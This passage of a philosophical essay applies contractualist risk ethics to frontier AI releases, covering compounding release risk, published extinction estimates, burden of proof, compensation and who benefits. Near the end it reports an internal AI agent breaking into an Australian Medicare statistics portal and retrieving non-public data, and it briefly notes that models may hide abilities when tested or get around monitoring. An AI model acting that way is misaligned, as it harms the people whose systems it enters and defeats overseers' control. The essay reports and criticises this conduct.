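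Curran recognises that reasoning of this kind threatens to forbid sensible precautions. In her example, from *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, a volcano has a 0.05 percent chance of erupting and killing a city of ten million. The government can either protect the city or pay for an expensive treatment for one dying patient, Donald. Protecting the city would save 5,000 lives on average, yet on both views the government should save Donald. Curran calls this a hard bullet to bite.

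She answers that an ex post contractualist can judge whole programmes. A government that prepares for many eruptions, floods and earthquakes can expect to save somebody, even if each project will probably save no one. She admits two weaknesses. A programme with a 70 percent chance of saving lives still generates weaker complaints than Donald's, unless we allow some adding up. And a useless project could pass the test if it were attached to a good programme. She also suggests looking at why the chance of success is low. Evacuation plans and earthquake-resistant buildings work when disaster strikes, so over a long enough period they will almost certainly save someone, whereas efforts to steer the far future don't become more reliable with time.

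Safety research on present AI systems falls between the two. It could protect people who are alive now, but because extinction can happen only once, nobody can build confidence in the research by seeing how often it prevents extinction.

All these cases are about a donor or government that could reduce a danger but spends the money on something else. We can infer much less from them about the people who create the danger. Arthur can remove only a tiny part of the risk, but a company that alone imposes a 1 percent risk of extinction can remove all of it by stopping. Each person's complaint against the company is then 0.1 points, a hundred times the gain from the safety efforts that Rethink Priorities considers. The competing claims may also be weaker, since Arthur's money would otherwise save ten lives, while the company may only have to give up sales. Rethink Priorities remarks that causing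 small harms to many people to help one person seems harder to justify than failing to prevent those harms.

A contractualist can therefore tell Arthur to treat the patients and tell the company to stop. Arthur can tell the people he leaves exposed that somebody else would have died without the money. The company can say something similar only if other people, such as the patient who can't wait for Bostrom's medicine, would suffer a serious loss without its product.

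## Which risk has to be justified, and on whose estimate?

The risk from frontier AI comes from several companies, each releasing one model after another. Someone exposed to it could ask for a justification of a single release, of one company's programme, or of the whole industry's development. The answer may depend on which she asks about, since the risk from one model can be tiny even when the combined risk is not.

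Scanlon's test gives a company little freedom to justify the risk of each release separately. Because the test applies to principles, letting one company release a model at a certain level of risk means letting every company do so, as often as it likes. Each release also threatens the same people, and the individualist restriction allows adding up the risks within each person's life.

### Two percent at a time

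Häggström makes the point with a number from Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked on safety at OpenAI. In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and said his own might be as high as 2 percent. Häggström supposes that Altman finds this risk acceptable for GPT-5. Presumably Altman would think the same about GPT-6 and GPT-7, and other companies would think the same about their models. If each release carries a 2 percent risk, the chance of having avoided catastrophe after *n* releases is 0.98 to the *n*th power. That chance is 82 percent after ten releases and first falls below 50 percent after 35.

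The calculation assumes only that each release carries a 2 percent risk given that humanity has survived the earlier ones, which is what a developer accepts if it applies the same limit to each release. The releases need not be independent. The risk could fall over time. If all models shared a flaw that would have shown itself at once, surviving GPT-5 should lower our estimate of the risk from GPT-6. But later models are usually more capable, so we learn little about them from surviving one that was too weak to do much harm.

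Aaronson named 2 percent as the total risk he would accept for one enormous benefit, not for each model. If we spread that total evenly over 35 releases, each may carry only about 0.06 percent, or 1 in 1,700.

The benefits also add up, as a defender of the industry can fairly reply, but probably less steadily than the risks. When a company releases a model about as good as one its rival already sells, users gain little, while everyone may bear as much added risk as the rival's model imposed. A limit on total risk would solve this, but the companies would have to agree on how to share it, or the first to release would use up everyone's allowance.

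### If others would build it anyway

Developers can argue for an even smaller unit of risk, so that a company answers only for the difference it makes to the risk. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) describes what is happening with AI as "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". One critic, thezvi, objects in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that the essay rules out doing much to slow down because others will go ahead regardless.

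Anthropic has written a version of the argument into its own rules. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, someone who helped devise such policies in 2023 recalls the original idea that a company would declare it unsafe to train a model with certain abilities until certain protections were in place. Anthropic used to promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, explains why the company dropped that promise. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible developers could no longer do safety research.

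The claim that stopping would achieve little is different from the claim that it would make things worse. Suppose that five companies together create a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and that if any one of them stopped, the risk would fall only to 9.8 percent. Each company can truthfully tell an exposed person that it adds only 0.02 points to her complaint on the ten-point scale. All five can tell her this, yet her complaint is still a whole point. Each excuse is true only because the other four companies act on theirs. If the principle is that a company may go ahead whenever its rivals would, all five may go ahead, and she can object to the entire 10 percent.

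Still, principles can take account of what other people will do. If four companies really won't stop, the fifth would reduce her risk by only 0.02 points by stopping, and perhaps she can't demand much of it for so small a reduction. But the fifth company can honestly offer her this reason only if it would stop when the others did. Anthropic goes some way towards this by committing to follow its stricter recommendations for the industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It also admits that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", although it thinks that situation likely enough to prepare for. An exposed person might accept a rule for that situation and still want to know what justifies the risk in the meantime.

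The claim that stopping would make things worse is a better reason, because it appeals to her own safety. If the risk is 10 percent with a careful company in the race and 11 percent without it, she has reason to want that company to stay, and an ex ante contractualist could tell her so. But every company may believe this about itself, and they can't all be more careful than the rest. The comparison also has to include the fact that a strong competitor gives its rivals a reason to hurry. Even if the careful company should stay in the race, it needs a further reason for any release it could hold back without losing its influence.

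GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* raises the worry that other companies will use the new policy "as an excuse to weaken their commitments". If they did, the permission Anthropic gave itself in order to keep the risk down would have helped to increase it. GovAI still thinks it better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain promises it won't follow.

### What the published estimates measure

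The percentages in those examples are invented. Real estimates vary widely, partly because people have answered different questions. The survey result in the table comes from The Texas Orator's *Our Final Invention?* (2024). Both estimates by Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, come from *The Problem*, which calls for an aggressive policy response to the danger. Elon Musk's estimate comes from a secondhand list in newellstreet's *On AI Doom*.

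| Whose estimate | When | What it covers | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median AI researcher in a survey | 2024 or earlier | The long-run effect of advanced AI is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" | 5% |
| Aaronson | 2023 | The race to build generative AI plays a central causal role in human extinction | about 2% |
| Amodei | 2023 | A catastrophe | 10–25% |
| Hinton, as advice to governments | undated | AI wipes out humanity within 20 years | 10% |
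| Hinton, speaking for himself | April 2024 | "The existential threat" | more than 50% |
| Häggström | August 2025 | Extinction caused by AI | well into double digits |
| Musk | undated | Human extinction from AI | 20% |

Some of these people were estimating the chance of extinction, and others the chance of a broader class of disasters. Only one estimate includes a date by which the disaster would happen. The list that includes Musk's figure also gives researchers' median estimate as above 10 percent, twice the survey's result, so even the median view in the profession is uncertain. Most of the estimates with known dates are two or three years old, which is a long time in this field.

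In a later post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson explains that his estimate depends heavily on the question. He gives a probability far above 2 percent to an existential catastrophe this century from any cause, including nuclear war and climate change. He expects AI to play some part in it, because AI will play some part in everything. His 2 percent is for AI being central to our extinction, and he thinks AI is at least as likely to be central to saving us.

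For an ex ante contractualist, a woman has no complaint about her risk of dying in a catastrophe if AI adds two percentage points to it and removes two by preventing other catastrophes. A developer who relies on this argument has to justify both numbers.

The way Aaronson reached 2 percent is a reason not to take such numbers too seriously. In *On being wrong about AI*, he jokes that he used a "rigorous Bayesian methodology", taking the geometric mean of the 50 percent that his friends in the rationalist community might find sane and the 0.1 percent that his other friends might. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the product, is 2.2 percent, while the ordinary average is 25 percent. An exposed person's complaint is therefore either 0.2 points or 2.5, depending on which average is used.

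Aaronson may no longer hold the view. His *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* discusses a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone. He writes there that he failed to see as far ahead as they did and that the least he can do is update.

### Whose estimate a complaint should use

With this much disagreement, we can't just multiply the harm by its probability, because we first have to decide whose probability to use. Hansson points out that decision theorists speak of risk when we know the probabilities and of uncertainty when we don't know them precisely enough. Dice and coins are almost the only clear cases of risk. In most other cases, he says, people choose to simplify a problem by treating its probabilities as known. Hansson (2009), in *From the casino to the jungle*, uses the term "tuxedo fallacy" for proceeding as if we had reliable probabilities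 for every outcome, as a gambler does at roulette.

An expert's exact figure doesn't remove the uncertainty for everyone else. Hansson thinks that for people outside a field, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the danger. Suppose a developer argues that its model has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe. We think there is a 1 percent chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, and that if it does, the risk is 5 percent. Our own estimate should then be about 1 in 2,000 (1 percent of 5 percent), which is 500 times the developer's figure. Almost all of that estimate comes from the possible mistake.

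A developer's own estimate is therefore a poor measure of the complaint, even if the developer is sincere, because the developer profits when the estimate is low and others may be unable to check it. But if its estimate is higher than everyone else's, that should count against the developer. If Amodei believes his own figure, he can't justify his company's work to an exposed person by quoting the survey's 5 percent, since he would be giving her a reason he thinks is false.

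Using the exposed person's estimate has the opposite problem. If she is badly misinformed, she could stop a harmless product, and if she is too trusting, she would have no complaint against a dangerous one. Letting people's own attitudes to risk decide how strong their complaints are raises a similar difficulty. Scanlon's generic reasons draw on commonly available information, which suggests using an estimate that a careful person could reach from publicly available evidence.

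Such people would still disagree about AI, so we need a principle for choosing within the range. Anyone who would die because an estimate was too low has a strong complaint against always using the lowest, and the patient waiting for Bostrom's medicine has a strong complaint against always using the highest. Hinton's two answers may reflect a similar problem, since he thought 10 percent was a reasonable number to give governments but believed the true risk was over 50 percent. The case for leaning towards caution is that we can end a delay when the evidence improves, but we can't reverse an extinction. But this doesn't help the patient, who will be dead by then, so caution can't mean waiting for everyone to agree.

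Hansson's alternative is to rely less on the estimate. He thinks traditional engineering handles uncertainty better than calculating probabilities does, because engineers use safety factors and several independent barriers. A bridge built to hold several times its heaviest expected load is protected even against failures whose probability its builder couldn't have estimated. In AI, the nearest equivalents are measures such as monitoring what a model does and restricting what it can access, both of which Anthropic lists. These are less reassuring than extra strength in a bridge, because a capable model might look for a way around them.

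### Who has to prove what

Häggström thinks that developers bear the burden of proof and should show convincingly that a model's risk is small before they deploy it. Hansson supports this by contrasting science with policy. Scientists require anyone who claims that something exists to prove it, which keeps science from chasing every unsupported idea. If we applied the same rule to dangers, we would have to treat a chemical as harmless until somebody proved otherwise. Hansson thinks it neither rational nor morally defensible to ignore early signs of danger just because they fall short of scientific proof.

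He also thinks that how sure we need to be depends on what is at stake. Suppose he is looking for mislaid ammunition, carefully checks a revolver and says he knows it is empty. Somebody then points it at his head and asks whether she may pull the trigger. He can reasonably refuse, although nothing about the gun has changed. A developer's engineers might be just as confident that their model is safe, and other people could still reasonably ask for more assurance. But the cases differ, because pulling the trigger benefits nobody, whereas some people may badly need what the model can do.

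In 2023, Aaronson put the burden of justification on those urging caution. As far as he knew, ChatGPT had killed nobody, and he asked whether wonder shouldn't outweigh fear until the harm reached at least 0.001 percent of what we accept from cars, power saws and toasters. A clean record is good evidence about the safety of toasters, which hurt a few people at a time, but weak evidence about the risk of a catastrophe that would happen all at once. Even if every release carried a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, there would be an 82 percent chance of getting through the first ten unharmed.

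His other argument is harder to answer. He thinks the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s felt sure they were saving the world, but made it depend more on fossil fuels and so helped cause climate change. Excessive caution has victims too, and they can complain. A developer therefore can't owe everyone a proof that there is no risk. How much proof it owes should depend on how much the people who need its product would lose if it waited.

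Anthropic accepts much of this burden in principle. It recommends that frontier developers "make a strong argument" that their AI systems won't carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. It would like third parties to judge whether such arguments are good enough, because developers may disagree about what good risk assessment is. But these are recommendations for the whole industry, and the company says it can't commit to following them unilaterally. It also says it aims to make the benefits of its models exceed their costs "from the perspective of the world at large". A contractualist would find this aim incomplete even if Anthropic achieved it, since the people who benefit may not be the ones who bear the costs.

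Häggström doubts that developers can currently meet the burden. They test models for dangerous abilities before release, but no finite set of tests covers every situation a model will encounter, and users have kept discovering new abilities in models for months after release. A model that can tell when it is being tested might also hide what it can do. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it wrote that the model was probably not yet able to replicate itself and gather resources autonomously, and that further research was needed.

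### When the risk is only our ignorance

By the time a company releases a model, its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, are already fixed. If there are circumstances in which it would turn against people, this is probably already true of it, just as the Californian in Dust already had the fatal gene. The 2 percent then measures only what the developers don't know. Häggström gives the example of the first nuclear test, in 1945. Some physicists had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, and the three who studied the problem found this very unlikely but wanted further work. The test went ahead. We now know that the atmosphere couldn't have ignited, but the people in charge didn't know that.

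Steuwer discounts complaints only for objective chance, but this does not give everyone a very strong complaint against a risky release. He does not discuss AI, so this is an extension of his view. In Dust, the government knows that somebody is doomed. A company releasing a model doesn't know whether anybody is, because either the model is dangerous and all eight billion of us are doomed, or it is harmless and nobody is. If we gave full weight to a complaint that may belong to nobody, we would have to forbid anything that might, for all we know, be fatal. It is more sensible to multiply the full ten points by the 2 percent chance that anyone is doomed. The result is 0.2, the same as for a fair lottery with those odds, so the view that protected the Californian gives us no extra protection here.

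The distinction still affects what the company could say to the victims. If a truly random event killed them, the company could say that each had a 98 percent chance of living. If the model was dangerous from the start, none of them ever had that chance, and Steuwer thinks these victims have the stronger complaint.

Ignorance also differs from chance because we can reduce it. Developers can study a finished model to learn whether it is dangerous, but inspecting a fair roulette wheel won't show where it will stop. Suppose that six months of inspection would catch nine in ten dangerous models with no false alarms. A model that passed would carry a risk of 0.2 percent instead of 2 percent. If the company skips the inspection, it has to justify nearly all of the risk by the burden of a six-month delay, which may be heavy for a dying patient and light for everyone else. If dangerous models tend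 to evade detection and the inspection catches only one in ten, a model that passes still carries a risk of 1.8 percent, and the company has much less to gain from waiting unless it can find a better test.

Some of the risk is still a matter of chance. Whether a dangerous model does any harm may depend on who steals it or what users ask of it, and these things are not settled in advance, just as traffic accidents are not. If there is a 4 percent probability that a model is dangerous and a 50 percent chance that events would then set it off, the risk is 2 percent, but nobody is certain to die even if the model is dangerous. Before training, whether the model would be dangerous may also have been a matter of chance, since nobody could choose or foresee the exact weights. Under Frick's decomposition test, the company has to justify the release separately from the training, using what it has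 learned since. It may therefore have had good reason to train the model even if it has no good reason to release it.

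## What is owed to people who bear the risk and gain little?

A developer can tell a dying patient that its next model might help save her, but it has less to say to people who bear the same risk and will get nothing from the model, or want nothing from it. Contractualists have mostly discussed such people through the example of Jeb, an Amish farmer. Rahul Kumar introduced the example, drawing on earlier work by Elizabeth Ashford.

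Jeb lives under a busy flight path. He rejects modern life and doesn't believe that flying really benefits anyone. Nobody asked him where the flight path should go. Falling debris from an aeroplane kills him in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, and in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* it takes his left arm. In the paper's example, ten million people live under flight paths and cannot enjoy the benefits of flying, and each has a one in a million chance of such an injury over a lifetime. On average, ten of them will be injured, so it is almost certain that at least one will be.

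Bob stood to gain from the traffic that killed him, so he had no ex ante complaint. Jeb does have one, because flying exposes him to a small risk and brings him no benefit. According to the encyclopedia, this makes it reasonable for him to reject flying. But a complaint wins only if it is stronger than everybody else's. If losing an arm costs three points on the ten-point scale, Jeb's expected loss is 0.000003 points. A traveller who would lose a thousandth of a point without aeroplanes has a complaint more than three hundred times as strong. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* therefore concludes that ex ante contractualism permits air travel, even if Jeb gets nothing out of it.

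Jeb's widow would still hear something worse than Bob's widow did, namely that other people's holidays mattered more than his tiny risk.

### Better answers for the farmer

Contractualists discount the motives of Curious, who climbed into the waste site because the warnings had made her want to look, as too unusual to count. According to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that Jeb's views can be discounted in a similar way. He has thought about how he wants to live, and a theory based on respect for people's ability to weigh reasons can't easily dismiss his reasons. Most people in his position don't have unusual views anyway. Many people under flight paths have nothing against flying but can't afford a ticket, and it isn't eccentric of them to object to the risk of falling debris for the sake of flights they will never take.

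The encyclopedia supports a broader principle. Jeb gains nothing from air travel, but he gains from living in a society where people may pursue their own goals according to their own values. An Amish farm depends on that freedom as much as an airline does. So he has reason to reject any principle that forbids reasonable ways of living whenever they put others at a small risk.

This is a good answer to Jeb, but it only justifies the freedom to fly. Jeb would keep that freedom if the planes took a longer route over a lake, so it doesn't explain why they must pass over his house. The answer is also weaker when only a few people can use the freedom. Almost anybody can keep a horse, drive or light a stove, and so expose the neighbours to some danger in return, but only a handful of companies can build frontier AI. An outsider has no real freedom to impose a 2 percent risk of extinction in return,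 and if many people did have it, she would soon be dead.

### What compensation can do

Kumar's answer is that a principle permitting flights should require airlines to take due care and should give anyone they injure a claim to compensation. Compensation here is whatever other people owe someone who suffers from a useful activity through no fault of his own, so Jeb's claim to it doesn't imply that the airline wronged him by flying.

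In *Just Social Risk Imposition and the Demand for Fair Risk Sharing*, Cai (2022) makes this a condition on imposing risks at all. Whoever imposes a risk must guarantee that victims will receive enough compensation to reduce their harm reasonably, and everyone who benefits from the risk shares the duty to pay. Cai's reason is that people can reject a risky practice if others could get much the same benefit with less risk. Better inspections make an accident less likely, and compensation makes it less bad for the victim. If passengers can afford both, Jeb can reject a principle that offers him neither.

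An ex ante contractualist seems able to accept this, since a promise of compensation improves Jeb's prospect. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that she can't accept it in the form that matters. Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for the loss of an arm. We could pay it to each person injured by debris, or we could pay 50 cents now to everybody under a flight path and nothing later. Both schemes cost $5 million on average, and both are worth 50 cents to each person beforehand. If we raise the payment to a dollar, the second scheme gives everyone better prospects, so nobody could reasonably reject it. But if Jeb then lost his arm, we would have to tell him that he had already had his dollar. The article calls this the callousness objection.

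Cai answers that a guarantee of compensation relieves people's fear of ending up injured and unpaid. The article replies that a one in a million risk frightens hardly anyone, and that a few more cents would make up for the fear. A defender could add that people dislike large losses and prefer insurance to a trivial sum in cash. The article answers that people must be willing to give up the insurance for some sum, and suggests $10,000. That sum is too large for the argument. Paying it to ten million people would cost $100 billion. If a hundred million passengers shared the bill, each would owe $1,000 instead of the five cents that insurance would cost, and could reasonably object. But people would probably take far less. If $2 were enough, each passenger would pay 20 cents, and the article's objection would stand.

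The ex ante contractualist has a better reply in Frick's decomposition test, which judges each action when somebody performs it. After the accident, we must decide whether to help a particular man with one arm, at a cost of a few cents each. His claim is by far the strongest, whatever he received earlier. According to the article, such a duty of aid creates a dilemma. If we owe Jeb only a ride to the hospital, we are still callous. If we owe him the equivalent of $500,000, ex post contractualists can rely on the same duty, so their view also permits flying and the ex ante view loses its main advantage.

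This second possibility is not so bad for the ex ante view, because the ex post view becomes more permissive only where money can repair the harm. If debris kills Jeb, nothing can compensate him. The article accepts that ex post contractualists may permit ambulances to speed, since more people would die otherwise, but perhaps should not permit flight paths over houses, especially over the houses of people too poor to fly.

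Even full compensation doesn't make every risk acceptable. The article describes a principle that lets you point a revolver with five of six chambers loaded at a stranger's legs and pull the trigger once, provided you pay for any damage. Both kinds of contractualist would reject it, because people have reason to object to being treated this way, however it affects their welfare.

After an extinction, nobody would be left to pay or be paid, so any payment would have to come beforehand, like the 50 cents. Paying beforehand would be less callous than in Jeb's case, because no survivors would be refusing to help a victim when they easily could. But the payment would have to be very large. By the same arithmetic, a 2 percent risk of losing an arm is worth $10,000. Paying that to eight billion people would cost $80 trillion, and they would be risking their lives, not just an arm. Cai's condition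 can still apply to lesser disasters if somebody sets the money aside in advance, since a company that caused one might be unable to pay.

### Who stands to gain from frontier AI

People can gain from frontier AI by using it, earning money from it, or receiving things others make with it, such as new medicines. Using it requires an internet connection, a device and often a subscription. The profits go to the owners and staff of a few companies, most of them American. Bostrom notes in passing that citizens of the country that leads development might benefit more than others, and that people who take part in a successful launch might gain "disproportionate profits and glory". He leaves these questions outside the scope of his paper, but his results depend on them because his model gives every survivor the same long life.

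Even in rich countries, many people don't expect much from AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) cites an August survey by JWS Research in which 44 percent of Australians saw AI as a risk, 17 percent saw it as an opportunity and 28 percent were conflicted. The survey measures expectations rather than outcomes, but a developer can't assume that the people it exposes to risk see themselves as beneficiaries.

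Some people also contribute to the product without having chosen to. AI companies want Australia to relax its copyright law so that they can train models on books and music. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the head of the country's recording industry association told an inquiry that artists would be "the roadkill". ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI* reports that the government has refused to exempt OpenAI and Anthropic, so they have to negotiate licences. Licensing gives some Australians a share of the proceeds, but as payment for their work, not for the risk they bear.

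There is a serious argument that the poor and the sick, who look most like outsiders now, have the most to gain. Bostrom points out that life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. Poor countries have younger populations, which narrows the gap in years left to live, but he says the gap remains. So poor people can, on average, expect to die sooner, and they give up less comfort if a launch fails. If we give extra weight to the worse off, as Bostrom considers doing, the best launch date comes earlier. A village without a doctor may gain more from an AI that gives sound medical advice than a city full of specialists would. Knowledge is also easy to copy once somebody has it. On this view, a rich person who calls for delay on behalf of the poor may be asking them to give up their best chance.

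The argument depends on the benefits reaching them. Scanlon thinks it is wrong to let a very bad thing happen to someone when a small or fairly modest sacrifice on our part would stop it, which he calls the Rescue Principle. A company that owned a cheap cure would therefore owe it to people who need it, even if the company had never put them at risk. Ashford has argued that the same reasoning requires even great sacrifices, as long as they are much smaller than the harm they prevent. But people do not always get what they are owed. Malaria bednets cost little, yet charities still have to ask donors to pay for them. Unless someone has arranged for the benefits of AI to reach an outsider, she has only a chance of receiving them.

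### The outsider's odds

We can put that probability into Bostrom's model. Suppose that a launch has a probability r of killing everyone, and that an outsider who survives has a probability s of receiving the medicine that would extend her life to 1,400 years. Otherwise she lives out her ordinary 40. The launch raises her life expectancy if

(1 − r) × [1,400s + 40(1 − s)] > 40

which is true whenever r is below 34s/(1 + 34s). If a successful launch adds only 20 years, r has to be below s/(2 + s). The table shows the highest risk she should accept if the alternative is never to launch.

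| Her chance of sharing the benefit | Success brings 1,400 years | 1,400 years, discounted by 3% a year | Success brings 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 3% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 25% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 63% | 4% | 2% |
| 50% | 94% | 28% | 20% |

Someone who is certain of her share of the medicine should accept a risk of extinction of up to 97 percent, as in Bostrom's original result, and someone with no chance of a share should accept none. Surprisingly, a 1 percent chance of a share would make a 25 percent risk worth taking, because the life she might gain is so long. She would still die at an ordinary age in 99 out of 100 cases where the launch succeeds.

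In 2023 Amodei put the risk at 10 to 25 percent. At that level, if success brings 1,400 years, an outsider would need at least a 0.3 to 1 percent chance of sharing in the benefits for the gamble to be worthwhile for her. She would need a 14 to 42 percent chance if she discounts the future by 3 percent a year, and a 22 to 67 percent chance if success brings only 20 more years. A developer's claim that the benefits will reach everyone therefore matters a great deal, unless success really would bring 1,400 years and the outsider cares about the distant future as much as about next year.

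Poverty can both raise and lower the risk a person should accept. A woman with only 25 years left and a 1 percent chance of getting the medicine should accept a risk of up to 35 percent, since she has less to lose. But if poverty also lowers her chance of getting the medicine to 0.6 percent, the limit falls back to about 25 percent. If her chance is lower still, she has less reason than the average person to want the launch.

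All these figures compare launching now with never launching. Delay is another option, and it suits an outsider better than it suits other people. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth of its value each year, an outsider with a 1 percent chance of a share should want the launch delayed by 22 years, until the risk is about 5 percent. Someone certain of her share should want a delay of 9.4 years. An outsider with no chance of a share should want the launch never to happen.

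Ex ante contractualism doesn't much help a person who has no chance of benefiting from the launch. If the launch takes place after 9.4 years, she loses about six expected years compared with never launching. If it never takes place, a person who is certain of her share loses 870 expected years. If every year counts equally, those left out have weak complaints, because they can lose no more than the ordinary lives they already have, while those who will benefit can lose centuries. A contractualist can reply that dying decades early is a worse loss than missing any number of extra centuries. She can also say that a person who will get nothing has a stronger claim because she is worse off.

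The calculation ignores the possibility that a launch leaves the outsider alive but without work, and what it would be like for her to grow old among people who don't. On the other side, it ignores benefits that need no distribution. If a successful AI prevented pandemics or wars, it would protect Jeb as well as everyone else, and even an outsider with no chance of the medicine could then have reason to accept some risk. The calculation also leaves out what developers and governments might do to raise her chance of getting the medicine, such as committing before a launch to supply treatments at a price her country can pay.

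### What each view would ask of a developer

Suppose releasing a model exposes an outsider to a 2 percent risk of death, and nobody has arranged for her to receive anything in return. Her complaint has a strength of 0.2 points.

An ex ante contractualist lets the developer justify the risk to an outsider by showing that somebody else needs the release more, but profits and convenience don't count as such needs. If a patient would otherwise die, and would recover a full life, the release must raise that patient's chance of survival by more than two percentage points. The developer must show that the patient can't get this benefit in a safer way. If a hospital could use the model under close supervision, the patient's claim justifies that use but not selling the model to everybody. The developer must also take any precaution, and offer any share of the benefits, that would improve the outsider's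 prospects by more than it would worsen anyone else's. Providing cheap medicine to poor countries would easily meet this condition.

Ex post contractualists would ask about the harms that are almost certain to happen to somebody, such as fraud or a break-in at a hospital's computer system. The developer should have a fund that can fully compensate for any of these harms that money can repair. Where the harm is death, the developer has to show that the release will prevent at least as many deaths, or harms of similar gravity. A shared catastrophe probably won't happen, and nobody could compensate for it afterwards, so the developer can only offer a lower risk.

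The mixed views add a duty that arises from what the developer learns. Lenman's view depends on what the developer could know when it acted, and Steuwer's on whether anybody's fate was already settled. Both give the developer reason to study a finished model before releasing it, and to hold it back if the study shows that particular people are in danger. The developer can't then justify releasing it on the grounds that those people once faced only a small chance of harm.

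Hansson's condition is the only one of these that gives the outsider herself a right to a share. The patient's need is not enough to satisfy it. If a fair exchange is necessary, the developer must either arrange one before the release, with benefits that will reach the outsider and some influence over her own exposure, or not release. Jeb is a hard case because he wants nothing the developer could offer. On a strict reading, he could block the release by himself, although a defender of the condition could say that he already belongs to a wider system of exchanges and accepts some of its benefits.

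Developers have so far spoken mainly about lowering the risk. Anthropic aims to do more good than harm overall, but this aim doesn't specify what the outsider will receive. Hansson would accept it only if the outsider received some of the benefits.

### An agent in Australia's health statistics

In June 2026 OpenAI gave some people who had no part in its work a small reason to complain. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the company had asked an internal AI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient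 records or personal information.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but the company did not warn Services Australia, which runs Medicare, until 10 September, at least 29 days later. It emailed the warning to an address where members of the public can report security problems. The government then lost more time. Agency staff took almost 36 hours to notice the email and confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

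The direct loss to any one Australian was close to zero, so on a theory that counted only welfare, they would have little to complain about. But the agency needed the warning to close the hole. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* quotes the home affairs minister, Tony Burke, as saying that the time between detecting a vulnerability and exploiting it has fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. By that measure, 29 days is a long time to leave a flaw open. The exposed people also had a complaint that does not depend on further harm. Kumar argues that everyone has reason to reject a principle that lets officials hide important information because they think the public can't handle it. OpenAI's motive was different, but the people who ran the portal were just as unable to protect it.

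OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, began his appearance at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October with an apology. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had delayed contacting anyone affected because it hoped to establish what had happened first, but had since learned that an early, incomplete warning is better. KBC reports that he also told the committee that staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts. Neither explanation is dishonourable, but both describe what suited the company's investigation, and a person who could have been harmed in the meantime has no reason to accept them.

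Kwon's promises were more useful. OpenAI now monitors training models in real time, with an alarm that goes off if one uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. It had reported another breach to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours. It was also spending more than US$500,000 a day on reviewing old records for similar incidents, and had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide. An ex ante contractualist would ask why the monitoring came only afterwards, since Australians could reject a training run that omitted a cheap precaution. Kwon could say that nobody had foreseen the problem, which may be true of this portal but is hard to say about internet access in general. He also suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites. This is sensible, because criminals will use agents too, but it would leave the people exposed paying for their own protection.

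On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, whose findings the government did not publish. The third, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". According to ČT24, the government plans to introduce a law in parliament in 2027, with a regulator that can check developers' safety measures, evaluate their models independently and impose heavy fines. Officials will also consider making it a crime to fail to prevent serious harm by an AI system. OpenAI and Anthropic now decide for themselves whether to disclose AI safety incidents, and both have said they would welcome a duty to report.

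HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law, that police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and that OpenAI is not expected to face consequences. Albanese called the breach minor. For a breach this small, a fine would matter less than the assurance that the next warning will come sooner, which a legal duty to report gives people in a way a company's promise can't. The agency could still fairly ask OpenAI to pay for the staff who worked through the night to check the flaw, the kind of compensation Cai's condition covers.

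The plan gives Australians some influence over the risk, which both Hansson and the contractualists think exposed people have reason to want. It does less about their share of the benefits. The defence minister, Richard Marles, said that Australia must engage with frontier companies to maximise its agency and the benefit to Australians. Australia has customers, a copyright law that the companies want changed, and a government that wants them to invest. A country with little to offer OpenAI would find it harder to get an executive to cross the world to apologise, although its people would face the same risk of extinction.
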